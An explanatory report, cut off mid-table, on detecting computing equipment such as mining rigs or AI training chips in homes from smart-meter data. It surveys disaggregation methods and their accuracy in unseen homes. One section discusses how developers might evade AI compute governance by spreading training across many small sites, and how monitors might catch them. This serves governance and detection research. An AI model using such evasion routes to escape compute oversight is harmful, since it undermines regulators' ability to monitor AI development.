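# Detecting computing inside homes from smart-meter data

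## What a smart meter records and why someone would look for computing in it

Load disaggregation means estimating how much electricity each appliance in a building uses from a single measurement where the supply enters. Researchers also call it non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM), because nobody has to attach a sensor to each appliance. In homes, the measurement now usually comes from a smart meter, which records electricity use at set intervals and sends the readings to the utility. Utilities collect the readings mainly for billing, but some have also searched them for signs of activities such as indoor cannabis growing and cryptocurrency mining.

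Computing is hard to detect from a home's electricity use. A kettle or a washing machine switches on, draws power in a recognisable pattern and stops. Equipment that mines cryptocurrency or trains an AI model may draw nearly constant power for weeks, but so may a dehumidifier or a pool pump. Whether anyone can tell them apart depends first on what the meter records.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, in watts (W) or kilowatts (kW, 1,000 watts). Energy is the amount it uses over time, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 1 kW heater that runs for an hour uses 1 kWh. Smart meters store energy, and dividing a reading by the length of its interval gives the average power. For example, a reading of 0.25 kWh for a 15-minute interval (0.25 hours) means an average of 1 kW.

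Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the average American household's power use at about 1.2 kW. German homes use much less. Sandmeier, Scharnhorst and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting residential power peaks for innovative tariff designs*, cite yearly averages of 1,958 kWh for people living alone and 4,919 kWh for households of three or more, or 0.22 and 0.56 kW. A computer drawing a constant 500 W would add about 40% to the average American household's use and nearly double that of the larger German household.

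However, a home's load is rarely close to its average. *Monitoring Home Electrical Power Consumption Patterns Using Secondary Wireless Meters* (Shrestha and Trenbath, 2025) reports minute-by-minute measurements from 17 Colorado homes, which drew roughly 0.5 kW most of the time and peaked at roughly 12 kW. In such a home, the same 500 W computer would use about as much power as everything else combined for much of the day, but would add only about 4% to the peaks.

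### What the meter measures, keeps and sends

A smart meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second, multiplies the two to get power, and adds the result to a running total, much as an odometer adds up distance. Recent Itron meters take up to 32,000 samples a second, according to Parshall. (The figure comes from an appendix that Parshall describes as AI-generated, but it is based on Itron's own document.) The meter then discards the samples and logs only the energy used in each interval. It uploads these logs in batches.

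The logs, or interval data, are what a utility ordinarily has. *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), from the federal energy regulator FERC, applies the official American definition of an advanced meter, which is one that takes readings at least hourly and sends them to the energy company at least daily. Many American meters record every 15 minutes. Sandmeier and colleagues report that 15 minutes is the shortest interval German metering law provides for. British meters normally record every half hour.

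Averaging over an interval erases short events. A 2 kW kettle that boils for three minutes uses 0.1 kWh, as does a 400 W computer that runs for 15 minutes, so a 15-minute meter records the same number for both. Only the following intervals distinguish them, because the computer is still running. Sandmeier and colleagues measured the effect of averaging using one-second data from two people who lived for three months in a laboratory flat in Karlsruhe. One-minute readings caught most of the flat's power peaks, but some peaks needed readings every five to ten seconds, and 15-minute readings frequently missed peaks. Averaging hinders a search for computing less than a search for kettles, since a steady 500 W load reads as 500 W at any interval, but it removes the fine detail that might distinguish a 500 W computer from a 500 W heater.

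Faster readings are available inside the home. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes a smart meter as one that lets customers and suppliers monitor consumption in real time. Customers do this through an in-home display, a small screen that receives near-real-time readings over a short-range wireless link. Suppliers normally work from the interval data. An added sensor can also pick up the meter's signal. In the Colorado homes, a device plugged into an ordinary socket received the meter's radio readings and relayed them over the home's Wi-Fi to the manufacturer's server. Shrestha and Trenbath got minute-by-minute data this way, but from volunteers who had installed the device. The devices did not give the volunteers' utilities the same data, which matters for every accuracy figure in the research literature that relies on fast readings.

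Some newer meters narrow the gap somewhat because they calculate power every second and run software that the utility installs remotely. An industry estimate that Parshall cites puts them at about 4% of American smart meters in 2021 and more than 25% by 2030. The radio network limits how much data they can send, since a meter can typically send one small packet every few seconds and shares that capacity with its neighbours. A meter could report a summary every few minutes, such as a count of sudden changes in load, but the meters in a whole neighbourhood could not all stream their raw readings. A detector that uses one-second readings would therefore probably have to run inside the meter.

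### How many homes have one

According to FERC, American utilities operated 128.4 million advanced meters at the end of 2023, which was 76.8% of all meters. Among residential meters the share was 77.3%, ranging from 25.4% in New England to 90.5% in Texas and its neighbouring states. *Electric Cooperatives Continue to Lead Industry AMI Deployment* (2026), an analysis of 2024 federal data by NRECA, the rural co-operatives' trade association, puts the share of advanced meters at 87% for co-operatives and 83% for the rest of the industry. Some residents can decline an advanced meter, and a Colorado law of May 2025 requires utilities to tell customers about that right before installing one.

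Smart-meter coverage is far less even in the European Union. *European retail markets for electricity and gas* (2026), from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, reports smart meters for 66% of monitored customers and coverage below 20% in several countries. ACER's *Smart meter roll-out across the EU-27 and Norway in 2024* (2025) puts household coverage at 100% in Denmark, 99% in Spain, 46% in Belgium and 2% in Germany.

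A heavy user in Germany would find it harder to avoid being measured than the country's low figure suggests. According to Sandmeier and colleagues, the law requires a communicating meter once a household uses more than 6,000 kWh a year. An extra 125 W running all year would push the average household of three or more people over that threshold.

In Great Britain, 75% of homes had a smart electricity meter at the end of June 2026, according to the energy department's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026). A remote search could cover only 71% of homes, because the other smart meters had lost their connection to the supplier and worked like ordinary meters.

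### The terms for judging a detector

Liu, Wang and Ma (2024), in *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring in Smart Grids*, write the disaggregation problem as a sum. At each moment *t*,

x(t) = s₁(t)·y₁(t) + s₂(t)·y₂(t) + … + s_N(t)·y_N(t) + e(t)

Here x is the aggregate signal, the power of the whole home. Each y is the power of one appliance, each s is 1 when that appliance is on and 0 when it is off, and e is measurement noise plus the power of anything not on the list of appliances. The meter measures x, and the method has to estimate the rest. If a computer isn't on the list, its power ends up in e, or the method wrongly attributes it to another appliance.

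Some methods estimate how many watts an appliance draws, and others estimate only whether it is on. The on/off methods require choosing a threshold for each appliance, the power above which it counts as on. Base load is the power a home draws when nobody is actively using anything. For example, if the refrigerator, the router and some devices on standby together draw 200 W at three in the morning, the base load is 200 W. A computer left running every night becomes part of the base load.

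To see how researchers score a detector, suppose a utility screens 1,000 homes, 10 of which contain a mining rig (equipment that computes continuously to earn cryptocurrency). The detector flags 30 homes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with a rig | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Homes without a rig | 22 | 968 | 990 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 8 of 30, or 27%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The false-positive rate is the share of homes without a rig that the detector flags, 22 of 990, or 2.2%.

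Nearly three in four of the flagged homes have no rig, despite a false-positive rate of only 2.2%, because the prevalence of rigs (the share of all homes that have one) is low. If only one home in 1,000 had a rig and the detector worked equally well, precision would fall to about 3.5%.

Disaggregation papers mostly score detection by periods of time instead of by homes. Recall for a dishwasher, for example, is the share of its running time that the method detected. A good score on this measure is weak evidence of how many of the right homes a search would find.

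### Who would search

Utilities have the most immediate reasons to look for computing. A mining rig that runs day and night can overload a connection or local transformer built for ordinary domestic use, and where the authorities have banned or restricted mining, it may be illegal even if the owner pays for the power. Some miners avoid paying by wiring their equipment around the meter. The household's readings then understate its use, so the utility has to compare the power entering a street or building with the sum of its customers' meters. The searches Parshall lists include one by a Washington State utility for home miners, one by Malaysia's national utility for stolen power, and one in Sacramento, where the municipal utility gave police lists of heavy users.

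AI governance researchers are interested in this question for a different reason. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on counting and monitoring the chips that train it, which is easiest when the chips are in a few large buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is roughly the demand of 80,000 households. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a developer could evade such rules by spreading training across many small sites. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

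The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI, treats this as a loophole to close. Its draft requires registration of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on the cluster's memory, which it estimates would force an evader to use five times as many sites. The paper relies on chip tracking from the start, whistleblowers and inspections to discover a hidden network, and does not list household meters as a method.

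There also appears to be no published proposal to search household meters for AI computing. Parshall's comes closest, but it excludes homes early on because of how much power the chips need. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1 kW in practice, and cooling adds some 60%, so a site with 16 chips needs about 26 kW, roughly what 20 American households use. That is at least half the capacity of the pole-mounted transformer that serves a typical group of homes, and the house would probably need a second air conditioner running all winter. Parshall therefore looks at commercial and industrial meters and at the power lines that feed whole districts.

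This is convincing for 16 chips in one house, but Parshall does not examine one or two chips in each of many houses. By the same figures, a single H100 would add about 1.6 kW, which would more than double an average home's use but is no more than an electric heater draws. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would take about 20,000 H100s two years. With one H100 per home, that run would need at least 20,000 homes.

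The real number would probably be much higher, because in DiLoCo every site must hold the entire model in its chips' memory. That constraint is already severe at 16 chips. Parshall's simulation needs 33,838 sites for this run under MIRI's memory limit, against 1,313 without that limit. A home with one chip would have a sixteenth of the permitted memory. Splitting the model between sites would ease the problem, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes that consumer graphics cards could then take part. The company Pluralis Research has experimented with this. Utilities have had to deal with home mining, but covert AI training in homes remains conjecture and is not especially likely.

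*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting a training run from the regular rise and fall in power as the chips repeat the same cycle of work. On simulated data-centre power, with an operator who doesn't try to hide the training, the method detects at least 96% of runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs at least two readings a second. A household meter with 15-minute intervals averages 1,800 such readings into one number, which removes the pattern.

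## How load disaggregation separates appliances

Every disaggregation method starts from the sum in the previous section, where a home's total power equals the combined power of the listed appliances that are on, plus a remainder. Separating the appliances is difficult because many combinations give the same total. If a home's power rises by 2,000 W, someone may have switched on a kettle, or a 1,500 W heater and a 500 W computer may have started together. Twenty appliances that can each be on or off have 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. If the home never draws more than 20,000 W and the meter reads to the nearest watt, each reading fits about 50 of those combinations on average.

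Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence-to-point learning with neural networks for non-intrusive load monitoring*, call the problem "unidentifiable" because one measurement cannot determine many unknowns. A method needs further information, such as how much power each appliance draws and how long it usually runs. The methods below differ mainly in where they get this information.

The power left unexplained is also large. *Ask for Any Appliance* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined seven public data sets from homes where researchers had put separate sensors on some appliances. The appliances that could be labelled accounted for only 6% to 35% of the power. In REFIT, a British data set, the unexplained part averaged 459 W, nearly as much as a 500 W computer draws.

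### Hart's method

George Hart developed the first disaggregation method at MIT in the early 1980s, with funding from the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body. In *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, Klemenjak and Goldsborough (2016) trace many later techniques to the version Hart (1992) published in *Nonintrusive appliance load monitoring*.

The method uses both real and reactive power. Real power is what an appliance turns into heat, light or motion. Reactive power, measured in volt-amperes reactive (VAR), flows back and forth between the supply and parts such as motor windings, and does no work. A kettle draws almost no reactive power, while the example refrigerator in Hart's *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* draws 250 W of real power and 200 VAR of reactive power.

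The patent by Hart, Kern and Schweppe, *Non-intrusive appliance monitor apparatus*, sets out the procedure:

1. Measure the voltage, real power and reactive power about once a second.
2. Correct for voltage. A heater that draws 1,000 W at 120 volts draws only 840 W at 110 volts. Multiplying each reading by (120/V)², where V is the measured voltage, gives 1,000 W both times, so a change in voltage does not look like an appliance switching.
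3. Find the steps. Wait until the readings have stayed within about 35 W for two seconds, then subtract the previous steady level from the new one. Waiting avoids the brief surge when a motor starts.
4. Group the steps by their real and reactive power. Steps that recur form clusters, while a rare step may be an error or two appliances switching at once.
5. Pair each rise with a later fall of the same size.
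6. Multiply the power by the time between the two to get the energy, and add up the energy from every run.
7. Name the appliance by comparing its power and running times with a table. A refrigerator, for example, should draw 100 to 500 W, and an electric water heater about 4,000 W.

Suppose a home contains Hart's refrigerator, a 2,000 W kettle and a 500 W computer that was already running when monitoring began. Other devices draw a constant 100 W. For simplicity, only the refrigerator draws reactive power.

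| Time | Event | Real power | Reactive power | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Monitoring starts | 600 W | 0 VAR | None |
| 18:05 | Refrigerator on | 850 W | 200 VAR | +250 W, +200 VAR |
| 18:12 | Kettle on | 2,850 W | 200 VAR | +2,000 W, 0 VAR |
| 18:15 | Kettle off | 850 W | 200 VAR | −2,000 W, 0 VAR |
| 18:25 | Refrigerator off | 600 W | 0 VAR | −250 W, −200 VAR |
| 18:30 | Monitoring ends | 600 W | 0 VAR | None |

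The same steps recur over several days and form four clusters, which the method matches into two pairs. In this half hour, the kettle ran for 3 minutes and used 0.1 kWh, and the refrigerator ran for 20 minutes and used 0.083 kWh. The home used 0.483 kWh, which leaves 0.3 kWh unexplained. The computer used 0.25 kWh of that, more than half the home's total, but it produced no step, so nothing in the record separates its load from the other 100 W.

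In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989), Hart lists "appliances that are never switched on or off" among those the technique cannot monitor, and adds that this hardly matters for utilities' research on electricity demand. It is a serious limit in a search for computing. Even a computer that restarts once a month would be hard to find. Its power would fall by 500 W and rise again a minute later, but the method pairs a rise with a later fall, and the next fall might not come for another month. The method also treats such rare steps as possible errors.

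The method can detect an unfamiliar appliance as long as it switches on and off. It builds its clusters from step changes in the home's own power use, so it needs no training data from other homes. If an appliance matches nothing in the table, the output still lists its power and running times, and a person can try to work out what it is. A gaming computer used every evening would probably appear this way, unless a heater with similar real and reactive power fell into the same cluster.

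In tests in three homes, a prototype detected 75% to 90% of the on and off events of the appliances it had identified. These appliances included a dehumidifier and a water pump, so the method can find some loads that resemble computing if they switch on and off. Large appliances were the easiest to identify. *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method* (Hart, 1984) reports that harmonics (currents at multiples of the mains frequency) added little for large appliances but could help distinguish those below about 200 W. Appliances whose power varies smoothly, such as dimmed lamps, are hard to follow because they produce no clear steps in power.

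The method also depends on frequent readings. For the half hour in the table, a 15-minute meter would record averages of 1,167 W and then 767 W. The 400 W difference does not match the power of any appliance in the home. Ordinary interval data also contains no reactive power, so it can't be used as the second axis for grouping the steps.

### Hidden Markov models

Hart's method interprets each step in power as it comes, so if it misses a drop, it may count an appliance as running for hours after someone has switched it off. A hidden Markov model instead finds the most probable explanation for the whole recording.

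In a hidden Markov model, each appliance is always in one of a few states. A kettle has two, off and on, while a washing machine may have separate states for filling, heating and spinning. The states are hidden because the meter measures only the home's total power. Each state has a typical power, and a table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from one state to another between consecutive readings.

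These probabilities also determine how long appliances tend to run. With one reading a minute, a kettle that has a two-thirds chance of staying on from one reading to the next runs for three minutes on average. A computer that has a 99.99% chance of staying on runs for an average of 10,000 minutes, or about a week.

A factorial hidden Markov model gives every appliance its own chain of states and adds up their powers. The best explanation is the set of chains with the lowest cost:

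cost = Σₜ [ (x(t) − p₁(t) − … − p_N(t))² / 2σ² − log T₁(t) − … − log T_N(t) ]

Here x(t) is the measured total, pᵢ(t) is the typical power of appliance *i* in its assumed state, Tᵢ(t) is the probability of the transition into that state, and σ is the typical size of the measurement noise. The squared term is large when the powers do not add up to the reading, and the logarithms are large when the explanation requires unlikely switching. For example, one 2,000 W kettle or two 1,000 W heaters could explain a rise of 2,000 W equally well. If each appliance has a one-in-1,000 chance of switching on in a given minute, the chance that both heaters switched on in the same minute is one in a million, so the kettle is the more likely explanation.

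Separating appliances is hard because many combinations of appliance states could explain each reading. *N* appliances with *m* states each have mᴺ possible combinations, so ten appliances with four states have about a million, and twenty have about a trillion. Kolter and Jaakkola (2012), in *Approximate Inference in Additive Factorial HMMs with Application to Energy Disaggregation*, knew of no exact solution except checking every combination. One common shortcut fitted the appliances one at a time, but it often assigned some of the power to the wrong appliance early on and could not correct the error later.

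Kolter and Jaakkola simplified the problem by assuming that at most one appliance changes state between consecutive readings, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of appliances. Their method fits both the total power and its changes. The changes help identify which appliance switched, and the total prevents small errors from accumulating. The one-change assumption is reasonable for readings a second apart, but several appliances may easily switch within a 15-minute interval.

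The method was tested on two weeks of data from one home, without a list of the home's appliances. A program collected the stretches in which power rose and later returned to its starting level, and grouped them into nine recurring patterns. Of the energy the method then assigned to particular circuits, 87% belonged there. This correctly assigned energy made up 60% of what those circuits used. For the microwave's circuit, the figures were higher, at 98% and 66%. On the circuit labelled "electronics", the method found less than 1% of the energy, partly because appliances on other circuits had similar patterns.

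In principle, a model of this kind can account for a load that never switches off, because it has to explain the level of the total as well as the changes. If the list includes a 500 W computer, the cheapest explanation may be that the computer was on throughout. However, Kolter and Jaakkola also included a generic component, z(t), for power that no listed appliance explains. It has its own penalty:

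penalty = λ Σₜ |z(t+1) − z(t)|

The constant λ sets how heavily changes in z are penalized. Only changes count, so a steady load adds nothing to the penalty, whether it is 500 W or 5,000 W. An unlisted computer that runs throughout therefore ends up in the generic component with the rest of the base load. Even a listed computer might end up there, because attributing its load to the generic component fits the data almost as well as attributing it to the computer.

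The generic component is still useful when an appliance is missing from the list, because it keeps the model from assigning that appliance's power to another one. Kolter and Jaakkola suggest repeatedly searching the unassigned power for new patterns. This might find a computer that runs overnight, although their procedure worked mainly for short runs and requires the load to switch on and then off.

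Another way to narrow the choice is to specify roughly how much energy each appliance should use in total, as *Signal Aggregate Constraints in Additive Factorial HMMs, with Application to Energy Disaggregation* proposes. For example, a 500 W computer that runs all day would use 12 kWh. The constraint helps if someone knows that the home has such a computer. If the home doesn't have one, the constraint could cause energy used by a heater or pump to be attributed to a computer.

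### Sequence-to-point learning

Neural networks replace these hand-built descriptions with a function with many adjustable parameters. Researchers fit the parameters to data from homes where sensors recorded both total electricity use and the use of individual appliances. This training is called "supervised" because the appliance recordings provide the correct answers, or labels.

In sequence-to-point learning, the method of Zhang and colleagues, each appliance has its own network. The input is a window of 599 successive readings of the home's total power, which covers about an hour if the readings are six seconds apart. The output is a single number, the appliance's estimated power at the middle of the window:

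ŷ(t + 299) = F(x(t), x(t+1), …, x(t+598))

Moving the window forward by one reading gives the next estimate, and repeating this produces a complete trace for the appliance.

Zhang and colleagues write the training objective in terms of probability. With errors that follow a normal distribution of fixed width, it amounts to minimising the sum of squared errors:

loss = Σ (y(t + 299) − ŷ(t + 299))²

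If a kettle draws 2,000 W and the network estimates 1,800 W, the squared error at that moment adds 200², or 40,000, to the loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss.

Earlier networks estimated the appliance's power at every point in the window. Because the windows overlap, each moment received many estimates, and averaging them blurred the sharp edges where an appliance switched on or off. Estimates near the ends of a window were also less accurate, because the network had readings mostly from one side. At the midpoint, it has half an hour of readings on each side.

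Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network trained to predict only the midpoint of a window predicts it at least as accurately as one trained to predict every position, provided that the networks have the same structure and training finds the best parameters. The first network minimises the midpoint error, while the second minimises the sum of the errors at all positions, so the second cannot have a smaller midpoint error. The theorem applies to data like the training data and does not guarantee the same result for a different home.

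The networks were trained on four British homes and tested on a fifth. The error averaged 15.5 W over five appliances, compared with 18.0 W for the same network when it output a whole window and 82.8 W for a factorial hidden Markov model. Averaging over all hours can make even a poor method's error look small for an appliance that is mostly off. For a 2,000 W kettle that runs 1% of the time, always estimating zero would give an average error of only 20 W. The network's average error for the kettle in the test was lower, at 7.4 W.

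Zhang and colleagues found that the trained networks had learned to detect step changes, typical running times and power levels, much the same features that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. A computer that runs throughout the window shows no step or running time, only a power level, and a 500 W increase could equally come from a heater or a pump. At six-second intervals, a window long enough to contain a two-day run from start to finish would need more than 28,800 readings. Methods designed for base load use longer records instead.

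An appliance that is absent from the training data has no network, because there are no labels to train one on. Its power is still part of the input and can disturb the estimates for other appliances. The method has no separate output for unexplained power. Subtracting all the estimates from the total would leave the unknown load mixed with every network's errors.

### A model that takes requests

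Several recent projects try to avoid training a new network for each appliance. FM4NILM, a model that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, takes the appliance's name and a short description as part of its input, for example that a microwave draws high power in brief bursts. The user can also add recordings of such appliances from other homes. The same network then estimates the power of whichever appliance the user requested.

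The researchers trained the network in two stages. They first hid 40% of each of 645,000 power recordings and trained the network to fill in the gaps, which requires no appliance labels. They then trained it on requests paired with the correct appliance recordings. Where a home had no sensor on an appliance, they left that appliance out of the loss, because treating its power as zero would have trained the network on false data.

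For each moment, the network estimates the probability that the appliance is on and the power it would draw if it were on. It multiplies the two to get the final estimate, so a 90% chance that a 2,000 W kettle is on gives 1,800 W.

For appliances included in training, this one model did about as well as twelve specialised networks. Its F1 score for detecting appliance runs was 0.56, against 0.57 for the best specialised design, BERT4NILM, and 0.46 for NILMFormer, a design from 2025. Its average error while an appliance was on was 252 W, against 324 W for BERT4NILM. Some of the test data came from later periods in the training homes, so not all of these results are for unseen homes. The model is small, at 3.7 million parameters, and processes a request in 5.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

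To test unfamiliar appliances, Wang and colleagues removed either the microwave or the dishwasher from every stage of training, then checked whether the detector could find it. They report F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC is roughly the detector's average precision as its threshold is lowered to find more of the real cases, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Appliance left out of training | Request | AUPRC | F1 | Average error while on |
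|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | Text only | 0.13 | 0.31 | 968 W |
| Microwave | Text and ten examples | 0.21 | 0.37 | 924 W |
| Dishwasher | Text only | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1,013 W |
| Dishwasher | Text and ten examples | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1,033 W |

With training on these appliances, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was about 0.50 for the microwave and 0.73 for the dishwasher. The examples contained usable information, since five microwave recordings without any text gave an AUPRC of 0.17, compared with 0.01 for five recordings of another appliance. The model could sometimes detect an appliance it had never encountered, but it could not measure the appliance's power. Its error was more than 900 W for a microwave that draws about 1,500 W.

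Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the microwave and the dishwasher to running time. Each example must fit in a window of 8 or 16 minutes. A microwave typically runs for about a minute, so the window holds the whole run, but the median dishwasher run in REFIT lasted 69 minutes. Lengthening the window to 32 minutes improved detection of long-running appliances included in training, but a two-hour window made results worse overall because it left fewer separate windows to train on.

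A computer that runs for a week is much harder to detect. Nearly every window would contain a flat line with no beginning or end, because even two hours is only about 1% of the run. The test appliances did not include a computer, and the training data contained only 11 runs of an electric heater, one of the loads most likely to resemble a computer. These results give little reason to expect a reliable answer if a user requests "a computer that draws steady power day and night".

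The model also estimates power poorly in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers excluded REFIT from training, the estimates for its homes were typically less than half the true power while the appliance was on. The estimates improved when the researchers paired a rise in the home's total power with the matching fall and took the appliance's power from the height of the step, as Hart's method does. On another British data set, UK-DALE, this reduced the error from 753 to 470 W for appliances with a clear, uninterrupted run. This approach can't measure a load that never switches off, because the load produces no step.

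### Recombining household signals

Supervised networks can also learn false correlations. Suppose people in the training homes usually run the dishwasher in the evening, when the heating is on. The network may then treat the heating's power as evidence that the dishwasher is running, and make mistakes in a home with different habits.

Liu and Fan (2026), in *Multi-Appliance Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Label-Preserving Aggregate Recomposition and Prediction Consistency*, try to weaken such correlations by changing the background. They subtract the labelled appliances from a home's total, which leaves a residual containing everything else. They then add the same appliances to a residual from another recording:

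original total = labelled appliances + residual A

recombined total = labelled appliances + residual B

If a dishwasher draws 2,000 W, the network receives a total of 2,600 W with residual A (600 W) and 2,300 W with residual B (300 W). In both cases, it should estimate the dishwasher's draw as 2,000 W. Real windows contain hundreds of readings, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

Training penalises errors on both versions and any disagreement between the two estimates beyond a set margin. If the estimates were 1,950 W and 1,700 W and the margin were 50 W, the second penalty would apply to 200 W of the 250 W difference. This penalty applies only if both estimates are already fairly accurate, so that a good estimate is not pulled towards a bad one.

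The new method reduced the average error from 14.8 to 13.1 W, from 8.9 to 8.5 W and from 15.8 to 14.6 W in one unseen home from each of three data sets. Only the first improvement was statistically clear, and the F1 scores for whether appliances were on barely changed. The new method also processed twice as many windows per training step as the baseline. Liu and Fan did not test the method's parts separately, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

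This training works against detecting an unlisted computer. The computer's power is part of the residual, whether it runs all day or only in the evening, and the method is meant to make the estimates depend less on the residual. In a home with a mining rig, the training should help find a dishwasher but not the rig.

To detect a computer, researchers would have to make it one of the labelled appliances. They could create examples by recombination, recording a computer separately and adding its power to the totals of many homes. Liu and Fan already do something similar for rarely used appliances by inserting recorded runs into other windows. But a computer that draws a constant 500 W adds the same amount to every reading as a constant 500 W heater. A network could learn to tell them apart only if the computer's power varied in a characteristic way that the meter's readings preserved.

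## How accurate disaggregation is in homes it has not seen

A utility searching for computing equipment would have appliance recordings from a few volunteers at most, but would have to run its detector on thousands of other homes. These unseen homes contributed nothing to training, so their appliances, habits and base loads are unfamiliar. Many published scores come from tests on the training homes, and most rely on readings every few seconds, which utilities rarely have.

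### An experiment with 20 British homes

In *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, Ombiro (2026) measured how much the choice of test homes changes the result. The data came from REFIT, which recorded the total power and the power of up to nine appliances in each of 20 British homes, roughly every eight seconds for about two years. For each reading, a detector used the home's total power to predict whether a particular appliance was on.

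Ombiro combined seven conventional machine-learning models, such as decision trees, with two sets of input features and four ways of handling appliances that are rarely on. Across five appliances, that makes 280 combinations, and Ombiro ran two tests on each of the 270 that were possible. The pooled test mixed the readings from all the homes, trained on four-fifths of them and tested on the rest, so every test home had also supplied training data. The unseen-home test kept three or four whole homes at a time out of training and tested on those.

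The table shows F1 scores for the combinations that did best in the pooled test and for a neural network that Ombiro tested for comparison.

| Appliance | Share of readings when on | Pooled test | Unseen homes | Neural network, unseen homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 31.5% | 0.556 | 0.474 | 0.497 |
| Washing machine | 3.1% | 0.532 | 0.474 | 0.632 |
| Dishwasher | 4.7% | 0.512 | 0.224 | 0.390 |
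| Kettle | 0.6% | 0.570 | 0.421 | 0.533 |
| Microwave | 0.4% | 0.324 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| Average, weighted by "on" readings | | 0.548 | 0.447 | 0.496 |

Every appliance was harder to detect in unseen homes. Detection fell most for the dishwasher, from 38% of its running time in the pooled test to 16% in unseen homes.

Fridges account for 79% of all "on" readings, so they dominate the weighted average and make the poor fridge result hard to see. In unseen homes, the trained detector's F1 score for fridges was 0.47, no better than the 0.48 a detector would get by marking every reading as "on". That baseline has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.315, because a fridge runs almost a third of the time. The plain average over the five appliances is a better guide, and it fell from 0.499 to 0.363.

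For appliances that are rarely on, accuracy, the share of readings a detector labels correctly, is as misleading as average error. With only the basic features and no correction for rare appliances, two of the models had an accuracy of 0.996 even though they never detected the microwave and their F1 score was 0. Over all 270 combinations, accuracy averaged 0.862 and F1 only 0.278.

A detector that always reports "on" would be right at every reading in a home with a computer that never switches off, and wrong at every reading in a home without one. A useful test would therefore count homes instead of readings, and 20 homes are too few for that.

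### Why testing on the training homes inflates the score

Readings from one home are similar because they share the same appliances and base load, and the residents tend to run the dishwasher at the same time of day. A model can learn these details and score well on other readings from that home, but they are of little use in other homes.

Near-duplicate readings also contribute to the inflation. Some of Ombiro's features summarise the last two minutes of power, so two readings taken eight seconds apart have almost the same features, and a random split may put one in the training data and the other in the test data. But most of the inflation probably comes from differences between homes. In unseen homes, F1 scores fell by an average of 0.031 for detectors that used only the current power and the hour of day, compared with 0.047 for those with the two-minute features.

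A pooled test can also lead researchers to choose the wrong detector. The detector that won the pooled test was not the best in unseen homes for any of the five appliances. For the dishwasher, another detector scored 0.374 in unseen homes, against 0.224 for the pooled winner, although Ombiro could identify it only from its results in the test homes. When Ombiro instead chose among a smaller group of detectors by holding out homes within the training data, the dishwasher score rose by 0.110, but the gain across all five appliances was small.

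Correcting for rare appliances helped more in unseen homes than in the pooled test. One correction, class weighting, makes mistakes on the rarer "on" readings count for more during training. It raised the average F1 score by 32% in the pooled test and by 69% in unseen homes. Ombiro attributes this to uncorrected models learning how often and when the training households use an appliance, which may be wrong for a new household.

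Ombiro also calculated how much of the variation in F1 scores each choice explained. In the pooled test, the appliance explained 38%, the features 13%, the model 8% and the correction for rare appliances 2%. In unseen homes, the model's share fell to 4% and the correction's rose to 9%. In a separate analysis of 35 of the combinations, the choice of test homes explained 27% of the variation, about six times as much as the model. The kettle detector, for example, scored 0.229 in one group of homes and 0.591 in another.

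The two-minute features raised the average F1 score by 52% in both tests. Most of them measure how power varies, including its spread and the size of recent jumps, so they would probably help less with a computer that draws constant power.

The neural network did only slightly better than the older models. With a standard threshold for deciding that an appliance was on, it had a weighted F1 score of 0.450. It detected more than 92% of the kettle's running time, but fewer than one in ten of its "on" predictions for the kettle were correct. Ombiro then calibrated the network, using homes set aside from the training data to choose the threshold and the length of training, and the score rose to 0.496. The older models had no calibrated threshold, so the comparison favours the network.

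These scores are far below the 0.78 to 0.91 that Pirnat and colleagues list for neural networks on REFIT. Their comparison used artificially combined signals, and it is unclear whether the test homes were separate from the training homes, so their figures are not a reliable guide to performance in a new home. Ombiro's network was small and its design was not tuned, so a stronger one might do better.

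### What half-hourly readings still reveal

With half-hourly data, researchers often try only to detect whether a home has a given appliance. *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 classifiers on 13 detection tasks. The data included two sets of French homes from the electricity company EDF and one of 4,225 Irish homes, whose residents had listed their appliances in questionnaires. For REFIT, where sensors recorded the appliances, the task was to detect whether an appliance had run on a given day. All the tests used homes left out of training.

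The researchers scored the classifiers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for homes with the appliance and the F1 score for homes without it. Tossing a coin would score just under 0.5 on most of these tasks. The table gives the best of the 11 scores for each task, which slightly overstates the accuracy a utility could expect, because it would have to choose a classifier without knowing the test results.

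| Task | French homes, 1 year | French homes, 6 months | Irish homes, 18 months | REFIT, 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 | – |
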